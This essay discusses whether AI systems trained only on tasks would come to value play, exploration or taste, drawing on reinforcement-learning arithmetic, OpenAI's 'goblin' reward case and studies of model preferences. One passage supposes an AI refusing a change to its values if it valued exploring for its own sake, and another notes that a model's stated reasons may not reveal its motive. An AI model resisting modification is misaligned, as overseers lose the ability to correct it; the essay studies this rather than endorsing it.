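Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an agent doesn't need curiosity to explore where it can't foresee the benefit, because it can learn from past cases how often exploring turns up something useful. A curious person might dig up an odd patch of soil just to see what is there, and find treasure. Suppose that one odd patch in 500 hides something worth 1,000 hours of work, and that checking a patch takes an hour. Each check then yields the equivalent of two hours of work on average, so an agent that had learned this could make a rule of checking odd patches without taking any pleasure in it.

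Such an agent would have no reason to add the pleasure. People open car doors to get into cars, and a drug that made opening car doors delightful wouldn't help them buy groceries. It might leave them opening and closing the door instead of driving to the store. A chess player who became fond of pawns would probably play worse than one who protected them only when this helped to win.

Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about boredom. They imagine a superintelligence that wants only to eat tasty cheesecake. It might spend a million years and a whole galaxy's resources trying every plausible kind, never the same one twice. Once it expected almost no further improvement, it would eat the best kind forever. At first it would seem to love variety, but it would only be searching for the best cheesecake.

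This shows that an AI could explore well without a drive to explore, but not that training would produce such an AI. Soares had made a similar argument in an earlier post, *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, and one reader asked how an AI would learn to plan its exploration so well. A curiosity drive gives an agent something to learn from before it can plan, so the reader expected powerful AIs to have one by default. This is a fair point about an agent that starts from nothing, but engineers can also make such an agent explore by adding randomness to its choices, and a language model learns a great deal from text before it has to explore.

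Yudkowsky and Soares accept that language models might get some useful strategies mixed into what they ultimately want, as people did. An AI rewarded early on for exploring at random might develop its own instincts about what to investigate, though these probably wouldn't resemble human curiosity. They think the AI might well replace those instincts later with a calculation that wasted less effort.

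Whether an AI would accept a change that made it explore less depends on how much it valued exploring. If it valued exploring for its own sake, it would have a reason to refuse, like Turner's robot that wouldn't press its own reward button. It would accept the change if it regarded exploring only as a means, or if exploring interfered with something it cared about much more.

### What else could become an end

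The argument that an AI trained only on tasks would acquire and keep a drive to play depends on five conditions. Exploring must earn reward during training. Reinforcement must strengthen the motive for exploring as well as the act, and the agent must still want to explore when doing so brings no further benefit. That desire must then survive the rest of training and be broad enough to count as a liking for play rather than a habit of opening one kind of box.

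*Not Playing by the Rules* (Chu and Schulz, 2023), a paper on children's play, gives a possible example from animals. Dolphins blow nets of bubbles to catch fish, and they may go on blowing bubbles when no fish are around. On this account, some play is left over from useful behaviour. It isn't clear, though, whether the dolphins learned to enjoy the bubbles because of the fish or would have enjoyed them anyway.

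The same steps would lead to many other ends. A coding agent earns reward by reading error messages, running tests, using less memory, getting access to files and checking its work. If exploring can become an end, so can any of these. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that wants 200 different things, none of them humanlike. For example, it wants code that uses memory elegantly, because an instinct for this once served a goal it has since outgrown.

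Exploring helps an agent most when the agent knows little, whereas checking one's work helps beginners and experts alike. If reinforcement turned means into ends, it would have more opportunity to do so with means that kept earning reward. An AI might therefore be more likely to end up with a love of passing tests than a love of play.

The human examples don't make play much more likely, because most activities that people come to love seem to offer some pleasure of their own from the start, and an AI may have no such pleasure to discover. So the argument from means and ends shows that an AI trained on tasks could come to value exploring, but gives no particular reason to expect that over the alternatives.

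### Ten steps in a hundred

Even if training gave an agent a drive to explore, further training might remove it. In a made-up example, an agent has 100 steps per attempt at a task and can spend 10 of them exploring freely. Each successful working step earns a reward of 1.

| Stage of training | Success per working step without exploring | Success per working step after exploring | Reward without exploring | Reward with exploring |
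|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.2 | 0.5 | 100 × 0.2 = 20 | 90 × 0.5 = 45 |
| Late | 0.9 | 0.9 | 100 × 0.9 = 90 | 90 × 0.9 = 81 |

Early in training, exploring more than doubles the reward, so reinforcement strengthens it. Late in training, the network's parameters already store what the agent used to rediscover in each attempt. Exploring then teaches the agent nothing useful but still takes ten steps, so reinforcement weakens it.

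In general, exploring pays when

(1 − f) × s₁ > s₀

where f is the share of the time spent exploring, s₁ is the success rate after exploring and s₀ is the success rate without it. If f is 0.1, exploring has to raise the success rate by more than a ninth. Once the agent succeeds on 90% of its steps without exploring, exploring can't pay at all, because even a perfect record on the other 90 steps would earn only 90.

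How quickly the exploring fades depends on how common it has become. The formula for the average change in log-odds, used earlier for keys, gives a rough estimate. If exploring is treated as one decision per attempt, with rewards divided by 100 and a learning rate of 1, the difference in returns is 0.25 in the early stage and −0.09 in the late one. If the early difference stayed the same, the probability of exploring would rise from 50% to 99% in about 430 attempts. Once exploring had stopped helping, the probability would take about 1,200 attempts to fall back to 50%, and about as long again to reach 1%.

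This assumes that exploring pays off within the same attempt. If it only improves later attempts, the usual update wouldn't credit it, because the return covers only reward from later in the same attempt. The agent would get better at the task, but the ten steps of exploring would count only as a loss.

Much of the play of young animals is of this kind, since pouncing may not help a kitten catch a mouse for months. Evolution can still favour pouncing because it selects for success over a whole life. Training that scores each attempt separately can't do this, so it is even less likely to produce anything like a childhood.

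### When the exploring would last

Exploring could last if the agent kept meeting new tasks. Suppose some of its tasks are new and resemble the early stage, while the rest are familiar and resemble the late stage. If the agent has to explore in all of them or none, exploring is better on average once just over a quarter of the tasks are new, because the agent gains 25 by exploring on each new task and loses 9 on each familiar one.

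But a capable agent can usually tell what is new to it, and it would do best to explore only there. Gopnik notes that most solutions to this kind of problem start with exploring and gradually shift to using what one knows. As the learner goes on, it has less left to find out and less time to use what it finds. She adds that exploring is worth more in complex and changeable environments. A varied training programme might therefore keep an agent exploring indefinitely, but the exploration that reinforcement kept would still be useful. A drive to explore where it was useless could survive this way only if the agent couldn't reliably tell new tasks from familiar ones.

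Exploring could also last if it didn't reduce the reward. If the agent had ten spare steps at the end of every attempt, reinforcement wouldn't favour or oppose exploring in them. Even if exploring reduced the reward slightly, training might take a long time to discourage it. If the reduction were only 1 point in 100, the probability of exploring would take almost 11,000 attempts to fall from 99% to 50%. An agent might also learn to stop exploring while it worked but still want to explore whenever it had nothing to do. Training wouldn't penalise this desire, though updates for other skills might still disturb it.

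Developers might stop training before the exploring had faded. In the example, though, they would have a good reason to continue, because an agent whose skill had only just levelled off would earn 81 when it could earn 90.

Recent experience with language models suggests that exploration often disappears early in training. Engineers track entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probabilities over the possible next words or word fragments, and is zero when the model is certain of every one. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps. Reinforcement makes successful choices more probable, so the agent tries fewer alternatives and has fewer chances to find a better one. According to *Scaling Up RL* (2025), making the model's choices more random during training only delays the fall. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement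 Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that the diversity of the training data and two settings of the training procedure influence how entropy changes.

Exploration can disappear while the agent still needs it. In *Long-MDR* (2026), a study of agents that do long research tasks, entropy sometimes dropped sharply while the reward was still below what the agent could eventually achieve. The researchers returned to an earlier checkpoint and resumed training with a stronger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why such measures are worthwhile. An agent that loses its variety early tends to end up performing worse, even though a perfect agent needs no variety in a finite task, where there is always a fixed way of acting that is as good as any other.

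Entropy measures only variety, and an agent that chooses randomly between two phrasings isn't playing. These results still matter for play, because an agent that hardly ever tries anything unusual gives reinforcement few chances to strengthen the habit of trying unusual things. They also show that engineers can keep a model exploring by slightly adjusting the training procedure, without having to make the model curious, as Gwern would expect.

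The remaining option is to reward exploring itself, but then the AI is no longer trained only on tasks. The right amount of reward is also hard to set. Suppose the designers give a fixed bonus for each exploring step in the late stage, when a working step earns 0.9 on average. The agent does best by working for all 100 steps if the bonus is below 0.9, and by exploring for all 100 if it is above. To get ten steps of exploring, the designers could give a bonus of 1 for each of the first ten exploring steps and nothing after that. The agent would then earn 91 by exploring for ten steps and working for the other 90, compared with 90 by working throughout.

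### Elegant proofs and pleasant tunes

Taste could survive task training more easily than play if it correlated with success. Suppose a coding agent's short programs pass their tests 80% of the time and its long ones 60%. Reinforcement will favour short programs, and may keep favouring them after the agent becomes an expert, because long programs still have more places to make a mistake. Writing a short program also takes no extra time. The proof-searching program's preference for short proofs could persist for the same reasons.

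Such a preference might be for mere shortness rather than elegance. A program can be short because it expresses an idea clearly, or because its author has crammed five operations into one unreadable line. Tests that check only whether the program works reward both equally. An agent that came to value shortness for its own sake might make its code steadily harder to read. Designers could discourage this by rewarding readability, but then they would be training the agent's taste directly.

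Music has no such link to most tasks. Yudkowsky and Soares mention the argument that AIs will value beauty because it is useful to people. Mathematicians rely on a sense of beauty to make discoveries, and a taste for music helps people coordinate and remember things. But an AI can keep exact records without setting them to music, and enjoying a melody wouldn't help it fix a bug or prove a theorem. The argument is even harder to make for humour, because scientists still disagree about what it was useful for.

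An AI trained to write songs would have to learn what listeners enjoy. That knowledge would help it earn reward whether or not it shared their taste, just as a composer can write a successful advertising jingle without liking it. The AI might still come to prefer such songs, even when nobody was listening, because writing them had earned it reward. It is hard to see how an AI trained only on code and mathematics could develop even this preference.

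### Taking the long way round

An agent that kept its drive to explore might still not play in the sense that people care about. Chu and Schulz showed how different exploring and playing can be in an experiment with 38 children aged four and five. An experimenter asked each child to help by fetching something in one room, and to play a game of getting something in another. One room had pencils in a cup within easy reach and others stuck high on a wall. The other had a box of stickers in the middle of a spiral marked on the carpet. Half the children helped in the pencil room and played in the sticker room, and the rest did the reverse.

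When the children were helping, 82% took the easy way, but when they were playing, 66% made the task harder by jumping for the pencils on the wall or following the spiral to the stickers. One child walked round the spiral five times, and at one point took the stickers and put them back before setting off again.

The children had invented a rule and then followed it efficiently. All but one of those who took the roundabout route to the stickers kept to the spiral, and those who wanted a pencil from the wall reached straight up for it.

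In a second experiment, children had to search for a ball or a button that played music. They could look in a small set of places or a large one, such as one drawer or twelve. Only 23% of the four- and five-year-olds began with the larger set when they needed the object for something, but 60% did when they were playing hide-and-seek. In a repeat, the figures were 25% and 75%. Most of the children who chose to play with the larger set knew that the smaller one would be easier.

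A drive to gain information doesn't explain this well. The children could see where the stickers were, and walking round the spiral a fifth time can't have taught them much about it. Chu and Schulz conclude that neither outside reward nor a reward for learning accounts for such play. They suggest that people enjoy inventing problems for themselves, and that this may help them think of ideas they wouldn't otherwise have.

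The experimenters used the words "play" and "game", so the children may partly have been showing what they thought those words meant. Chu and Schulz doubt this is the whole explanation, because the children made up their own rules. *Children's play differs from both exploring and exploiting* reports similar results from a foraging task and from children using an ordinary playset. Children told to play behaved differently from those told to explore or to collect rewards, and they tended to set themselves new goals.

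An agent with only a drive to explore would go to the drawer where it could learn the most for the least effort. Given a familiar spiral and a box of stickers, it would do nothing or look for something it hadn't seen. It might meet the definition of curiosity given earlier, if it gave something up to learn things it would never use, but it would have no reason to make an easy task harder.

Reinforcement would produce that sort of play only if inventing problems helped with the task. It might in research. A stuck mathematician may ask what happens in four dimensions, or what can be proved without one of the usual assumptions, and an AI rewarded for solving hard problems might learn to ask itself such questions. This seems more likely to lead from tasks to play than exploration alone. But the AI would be rewarded for the questions that helped, so it would also learn to recognize idle questions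 and drop them.

### Who would pay for it

Designers could try to give an AI a drive to play. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that an AI could in principle have any number of humanlike qualities if its designers knew how to produce them, but they think nobody is likely to produce the right ones by luck while companies race to build smarter systems. Rewarding play would be an obvious place to start, though an agent may not come to value what its designers reward.

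Competition would make even a successful design hard to keep. In the worked example, the agent that explores does 81 units of work while its rival does 90. A company that used the exploring agent would need about 11% more computing power to do the same amount of work. If customers paid only for finished work, the company would have to accept lower profits, charge more or remove the drive.

The cost could be much higher. In *LLM Daydreaming*, Gwern proposes that a language model should spend its idle time combining random pairs of facts from its memory. One model would look for a connection, and another would judge whether it was interesting enough to keep. Almost all pairs would lead nowhere. Extrapolating loosely from the human brain, Gwern guesses that this might make a model up to 20 times as expensive to use, and he doubts that many users would pay so much for an occasional insight.

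He does expect some laboratories to pay for a great deal of apparently wasteful thinking, because they could use the insights to train cheaper models. But they would be paying for the insights, and the judging model would discard whatever it didn't rate as valuable. The models that most people used would be trained on the results and wouldn't daydream themselves.

Human childhood also takes a lot of energy and many years of care. Gopnik reports that a four-year-old's brain uses more than 60% of the child's energy at rest, compared with about 20% for an adult, and that even in foraging societies, children can't support themselves until they are at least 15. Children can play because parents, grandparents and others feed and protect them.

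Designers could protect an AI's play in a similar way by setting aside time that couldn't be used for tasks and separately rewarding what the AI did then. Reinforcement on tasks would no longer directly discourage play, but the company would have to pay for the extra computing. It would also have to keep this arrangement in all later training, because play would start to fade if it again took time away from scored tasks.

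## What do language models show so far about play and taste?

An agent trained only on tasks has to get any liking for play from those tasks, but a language model could also get it from human writing. Before it receives any reward, it learns to predict a huge amount of that writing, including jokes, puzzles, parodies and poems. In *Claude's Constitution*, a document about the character Claude models should have, Anthropic says it expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default because of the role human text plays in its training.

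Reinforcement can strengthen only what an agent sometimes does. If a network with random parameters chose from 50,000 words, it would write any particular five-word joke about once in 3 × 10²³ attempts, so it would practically never be rewarded for that joke. A pretrained model can write a joke the first time someone asks. Rewards can therefore make it more playful fairly quickly, and penalties can make it less playful.

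After pretraining alone, the playfulness doesn't belong to any one character. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of the same model, describes interviews with snapshots saved during training. The base model, which had only been pretrained, was much less coherent than the later snapshots. It mixed first-person answers with passages that drifted into other kinds of document, some on unrelated subjects.

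A language model may joke even if reinforcement hasn't turned a means into an end. The model may be writing as a joking person would. Its developers may also have wanted the jokes. Anthropic, for example, thinks it may be desirable to encourage some humanlike qualities in Claude.

### OpenAI's goblins

The best-documented case of reward changing a model's playfulness began with complaints that ChatGPT had become too familiar with its users. OpenAI looked into the model's verbal tics and found that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, and use of "gremlin" by 52% (*Where the goblins came from*, 2026). The words mostly appeared in metaphors. OpenAI didn't find this alarming until GPT-5.4 used them even more often.

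ChatGPT users could choose a personality called "Nerdy", which was instructed to be a playful mentor who used humour to undercut pretension. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. On average, a Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as a non-Nerdy one.

OpenAI had trained the model with a reward for fitting the Nerdy personality. To check this reward, it compared the scores of answers to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward tended to score answers with those words higher. Those answers may also have been more playful in other ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the extra reward was for the goblins themselves. Mentioning goblins was one means of sounding playful, and the model did it more and more. The update would have strengthened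 this habit whether or not the goblins themselves raised the score, just as it strengthens a preference for red objects when the goal is always red.

The habit also spread to responses without the Nerdy instructions, although the reward applied only to responses with them. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both during training, as one would expect if training had made the word more likely in general. Adding 0.7 to a rare word's log-odds roughly doubles its frequency, whether it started in one response in 100 or one in 10,000. A rule that applied only under the Nerdy instructions would have left the other responses unchanged.

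OpenAI describes a second way for the habit to spread. Developers often use a model's own answers as examples for later training. If some of those answers mention goblins, the next round of training teaches the model to mention them even without any reward for doing so. OpenAI found many such examples in the data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

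OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, even though it never had a Nerdy setting. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, not to mention such creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant", as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. It also published a command that lets users run Codex without the instruction.

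### A value, a habit or a verbal tic

Retiring the Nerdy personality didn't test whether the model valued goblins for their own sake, so it wasn't comparable to sealing the mouse's chests. GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often because people could no longer select the setting that produced most of the mentions. GPT-5.5 learned from examples that already contained goblins, and its habit couldn't fade through ordinary use, which doesn't change its parameters.

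A better test would let the model choose between writing a story about goblins and an equally easy one about clockmakers, perhaps with a small penalty for choosing goblins. A model that wanted to write about goblins might accept the penalty, or it might steer a conversation about tax towards folklore. OpenAI reports nothing like this. The creatures appeared in answers about other subjects, which suggests a habit of style.

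The habit extended from goblins to raccoons and pigeons, so it was somewhat broader than a verbal tic. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.5 drew something much like a goblin when OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki asked for a unicorn made of text characters. The drawing is weak evidence of the habit, because language models aren't generally good at drawing unicorns this way.

The Codex instruction doesn't settle the question either, because people can also keep quiet about something they love when told to. But play in the sense used earlier requires the agent to keep varying what it does. The goblins don't look much like that, because the model kept making the same joke after OpenAI rewarded it for a playful personality.

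### What models choose to do

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models from ten developers a series of choices between two tasks and made them start on whichever they picked. They use "preference" to mean only a stable disposition to choose one thing over another, whether or not the model feels anything.

In the first experiment, models chose between two versions of the same task, one twice as long as the other. Some tasks were tedious, such as converting temperatures or sorting words into alphabetical order. Others were creative, such as writing crossword clues or inventing joke meanings for acronyms, like "Never Actually Starts Anything" for NASA. When tedious and creative tasks required the same amount of output, the models usually chose the short version more often for the tedious ones. If only the amount of writing affected their choices, they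 would have chosen the short version equally often for both kinds of task.

The gap tended to be larger in more capable models. Among the nine models that always reason before answering, its correlation with a general index of capability was 0.83. Among the nine that didn't reason first, it was 0.58, which could be chance. The more capable reasoning models chose less of the tedious work and more of the creative work. This is a little like the children who took the long way round the spiral, though a model might offer more crossword clues because it expects a user to want more.

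The second experiment used questions. The researchers first let the models write whatever they liked, then had a language model work out 20 questions that would prompt similar writing. They called these "leisure" questions and paired them with 180 real ones from the website Quora. From the choices, they calculated Elo ratings, a system familiar from chess. If two options differ by d points, then

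probability of choosing the higher-rated option = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

so a gap of 600 points means that the model chooses the higher-rated option about 97% of the time. Nearly every model rated leisure questions highest, often by hundreds of points. Requests to explain a concept or troubleshoot a problem came next.

These models' apparent preference for reflecting on abstract subjects over helping people with their problems may come from how the questions were written. A language model wrote the leisure questions and people wrote the others, and the study also found that models prefer well-written questions, so the models may have been choosing familiar, tidy prose. They may also have picked questions whose answers they were already likely to write, which needn't involve liking the subject.

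The results only partly support the idea that models come to love whatever earned them reward. Many of these models had trained heavily on programming, and they preferred coding when choosing among professional tasks. But they also preferred abstract reflection over troubleshooting, and explaining concepts over answering questions related to coding. Wang and colleagues conclude that the aims of training don't easily explain many of the preferences. However, they had no base models to compare, so they couldn't tell which preferences came from human text and which came later.

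Anthropic has measured preferences on a larger scale by having Claude models choose between pairs drawn from 3,600 realistic tasks, over 50 rounds, and it rated the tasks in a similar way. It also wrote groups of tasks that differed in only one respect, such as difficulty or how much invention they required, and compared each version with a fixed set of other tasks.

Anthropic found that Mythos 5 had the strongest preference for invention of any model it tested. The more a task called for something new, the more often Mythos 5 chose it, with no sign of a limit, and it also liked difficult tasks up to a point. Its favourites included building fictional worlds and constructing languages, while Claude Opus 4.8 favoured urgent debugging and rigorous mathematics. Anthropic made both models with the same broad aims for their character, so a taste for creative work may depend on fairly small details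 of training.

This is better evidence of taste than of play. The preference is consistent and extends to new tasks, and varying one feature at a time rules out many other explanations. But taste, as defined earlier, is a preference among things the agent knows are equally useful, and the tasks in the tournament weren't equally useful. One of Mythos 5's highest-rated tasks was to help a game writer with a scene in which a necromancer talks to the player instead of fighting. The writer was rushing to finish a demonstration, so the model may have liked the necromancer, the creative work or the chance to help someone in a hurry.

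### How far to trust the answers

How a researcher presents a choice can matter as much as the options themselves. In the Quora experiment, six of the 20 models favoured either the first or the second position by at least 200 Elo points. Given two equally attractive questions, such a model would choose the one in its favoured position at least 76% of the time. Wang and colleagues randomised the order and corrected the ratings for this bias, but someone who asked such a model only once could easily mistake the bias for a taste.

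A model's explanation of a choice doesn't necessarily reveal its motive. Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to choose between becoming more helpful and some change to the circumstances of all Claude models. It chose having them know basic facts about themselves 67% of the time, and finding out whether its advice had helped 65% of the time. Both figures fell to zero when Anthropic excluded responses in which the model reasoned that the change would benefit users, so what might look like curiosity may have been an attempt to help users.

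This suggests that Mythos 5 wanted the information as a means. The evidence doesn't quite come from a payoff-removal test, because Anthropic sorted the responses afterwards and didn't tell the model that users would gain nothing. A curious model would also produce these results if it had learned to justify everything by the benefits to users.

Anthropic's snapshots wrote that they couldn't tell whether they accepted their circumstances because these were acceptable or because training had made them accept them. The same doubt applies to a model that says it enjoys wordplay. If training rewarded it for sounding enthusiastic, its enthusiasm is weak evidence of what it would choose if enthusiasm weren't rewarded.

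A language model's attitude in interviews can differ greatly from its tone in ordinary use. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, had the most positive attitude in interviews but the most neutral tone in conversations on Claude's website, according to the commentator thezvi in *Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5*. Only 17% of its measured affect on the website was positive, compared with 26% for Opus 5.

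In the same review, Opus 5.5 went from describing persistent memory as somewhat desirable in itself to describing it as useful to other people, which is the reverse of a means turning into an end. Early in training, 40% of its responses weakly supported having a persistent memory. By the end, almost none supported memory for its own sake, though all still supported memory that users control. This evidence covers only what the model said, but if training can change a model's attitude to memory in this way, it could do the same with play.

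### The same essay many times

A model that likes creative tasks won't necessarily produce varied creative work. Wang and colleagues told each of their 20 models that it had some free time and could write about anything. They collected 20 essays from each model, and a language model labelled the tone of every essay.

| Tone | Essays out of 400 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Contemplative | 336 | 84% |
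| Whimsical | 19 | about 5% |
| Lyrical | 17 | about 4% |
| All other tones | 28 | 7% |

The subjects were similar too. Memory was the most common, with 38 essays, followed by attention with 28, and many of the rest were about silence, stillness or imperfection. Twenty people given the same assignment would probably have chosen more varied subjects, though nobody tested this.

Wang and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 that looked at this more directly. Wenger and Kenett found that models' answers resemble one another much more than people's answers do. Jiang and colleagues, in *Artificial Hivemind*, found that models often repeat themselves and one another. They attribute this to training on human ratings, which they argue penalises diversity and rewards consensus answers.

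The update rule shows how this could happen. Suppose a model writes whimsically 20% of the time, and raters score whimsical essays 0.1 lower on average than contemplative ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. With a learning rate of 1, the formula used earlier for keys predicts that the whimsical share will fall to 5% after about 180 attempts. This small average difference is enough even if the raters like whimsy and don't want every essay to be contemplative. Developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its pretrained behaviour, which can stop the decline before whimsy disappears.

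The 400 essays can't show that this is what happened, because Wang and colleagues didn't measure the same models before their later training. Asking a model to write about anything may also produce a contemplative tone, since people who write essays about nothing in particular often write that way. Still, the essays are consistent with the two earlier studies and with the fall in entropy during reinforcement learning.

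The models' behavior varied more in a separate test, where the researchers gave them a computer, web access and up to ten turns of free time. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw fractals and run Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which simple rules produce changing patterns of cells. GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. Some weaker models got confused by the tools and gave up. Drawing fractals unprompted looks more like play than writing another essay on silence does, though the models may have been doing what they had read that computers or programmers do for fun.

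Developers may also reduce playfulness while trying to improve something else. In *Opus 4.8 Part 2*, thezvi thought that Opus 4.8 had become more focused on tasks and less whimsical and curious, and suspected that a push for honesty and fewer mistakes was partly responsible. This is one experienced user's impression, but it fits Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.8 preferred debugging and mathematics.

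### Telling a drive from an imitation

A model that imitates a playful person may joke in situations where such a person would. If it had a drive to play, it should also give something up to play when it knew that nothing depended on the result. If someone blocked its usual way of playing, it should find another, and it should do so in more than one assigned character.

The cost is the hardest part to get right, because a language model has no obvious possessions. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) describes experiments in which models' actions could earn or cost them coins. A model that likes a subject should sometimes choose it even when that costs coins, but less often as the price rises. The researchers acknowledge that in some cases the models may have only compared the number of coins on offer, without weighing them against any interest in the subject. One model, Claude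 Opus 4, sometimes paused to reflect, but it gave a purpose even for this, describing it as beneficial for its own learning and development.

*Social Priors* (2026) comes closest to a payoff-removal test. It gave models a choice between creative and tedious tasks, using 30 of each. Models had to do the task they picked, but they could decline both. In some versions a user needed the result, while in others the model was to do the task for its own interest or nobody would read the result.

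Suppose a model chose the creative task 80% of the time when a user needed it. If this fell to 50% when nobody would read the result, the model would seem to like creative tasks only because they were useful. If it stayed at 80%, usefulness couldn't explain the preference, provided the model believed that nobody would read the result. But the preference could still be imitation, since the training text includes plenty of people who love writing limericks and do it even when nobody will read them.

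Repeating the choice while the model plays different characters would help. A model told to write as a humourless accountant should lose interest in limericks if it was only playing the part of someone who likes them. An interest that persisted across characters wouldn't be enough evidence by itself, because the goblins also appeared outside the character that training had rewarded for them, and they were probably just a habit. The model would also have to give up something else to write limericks, and switch to riddles or puns if someone banned them. None of these studies combines all these tests.
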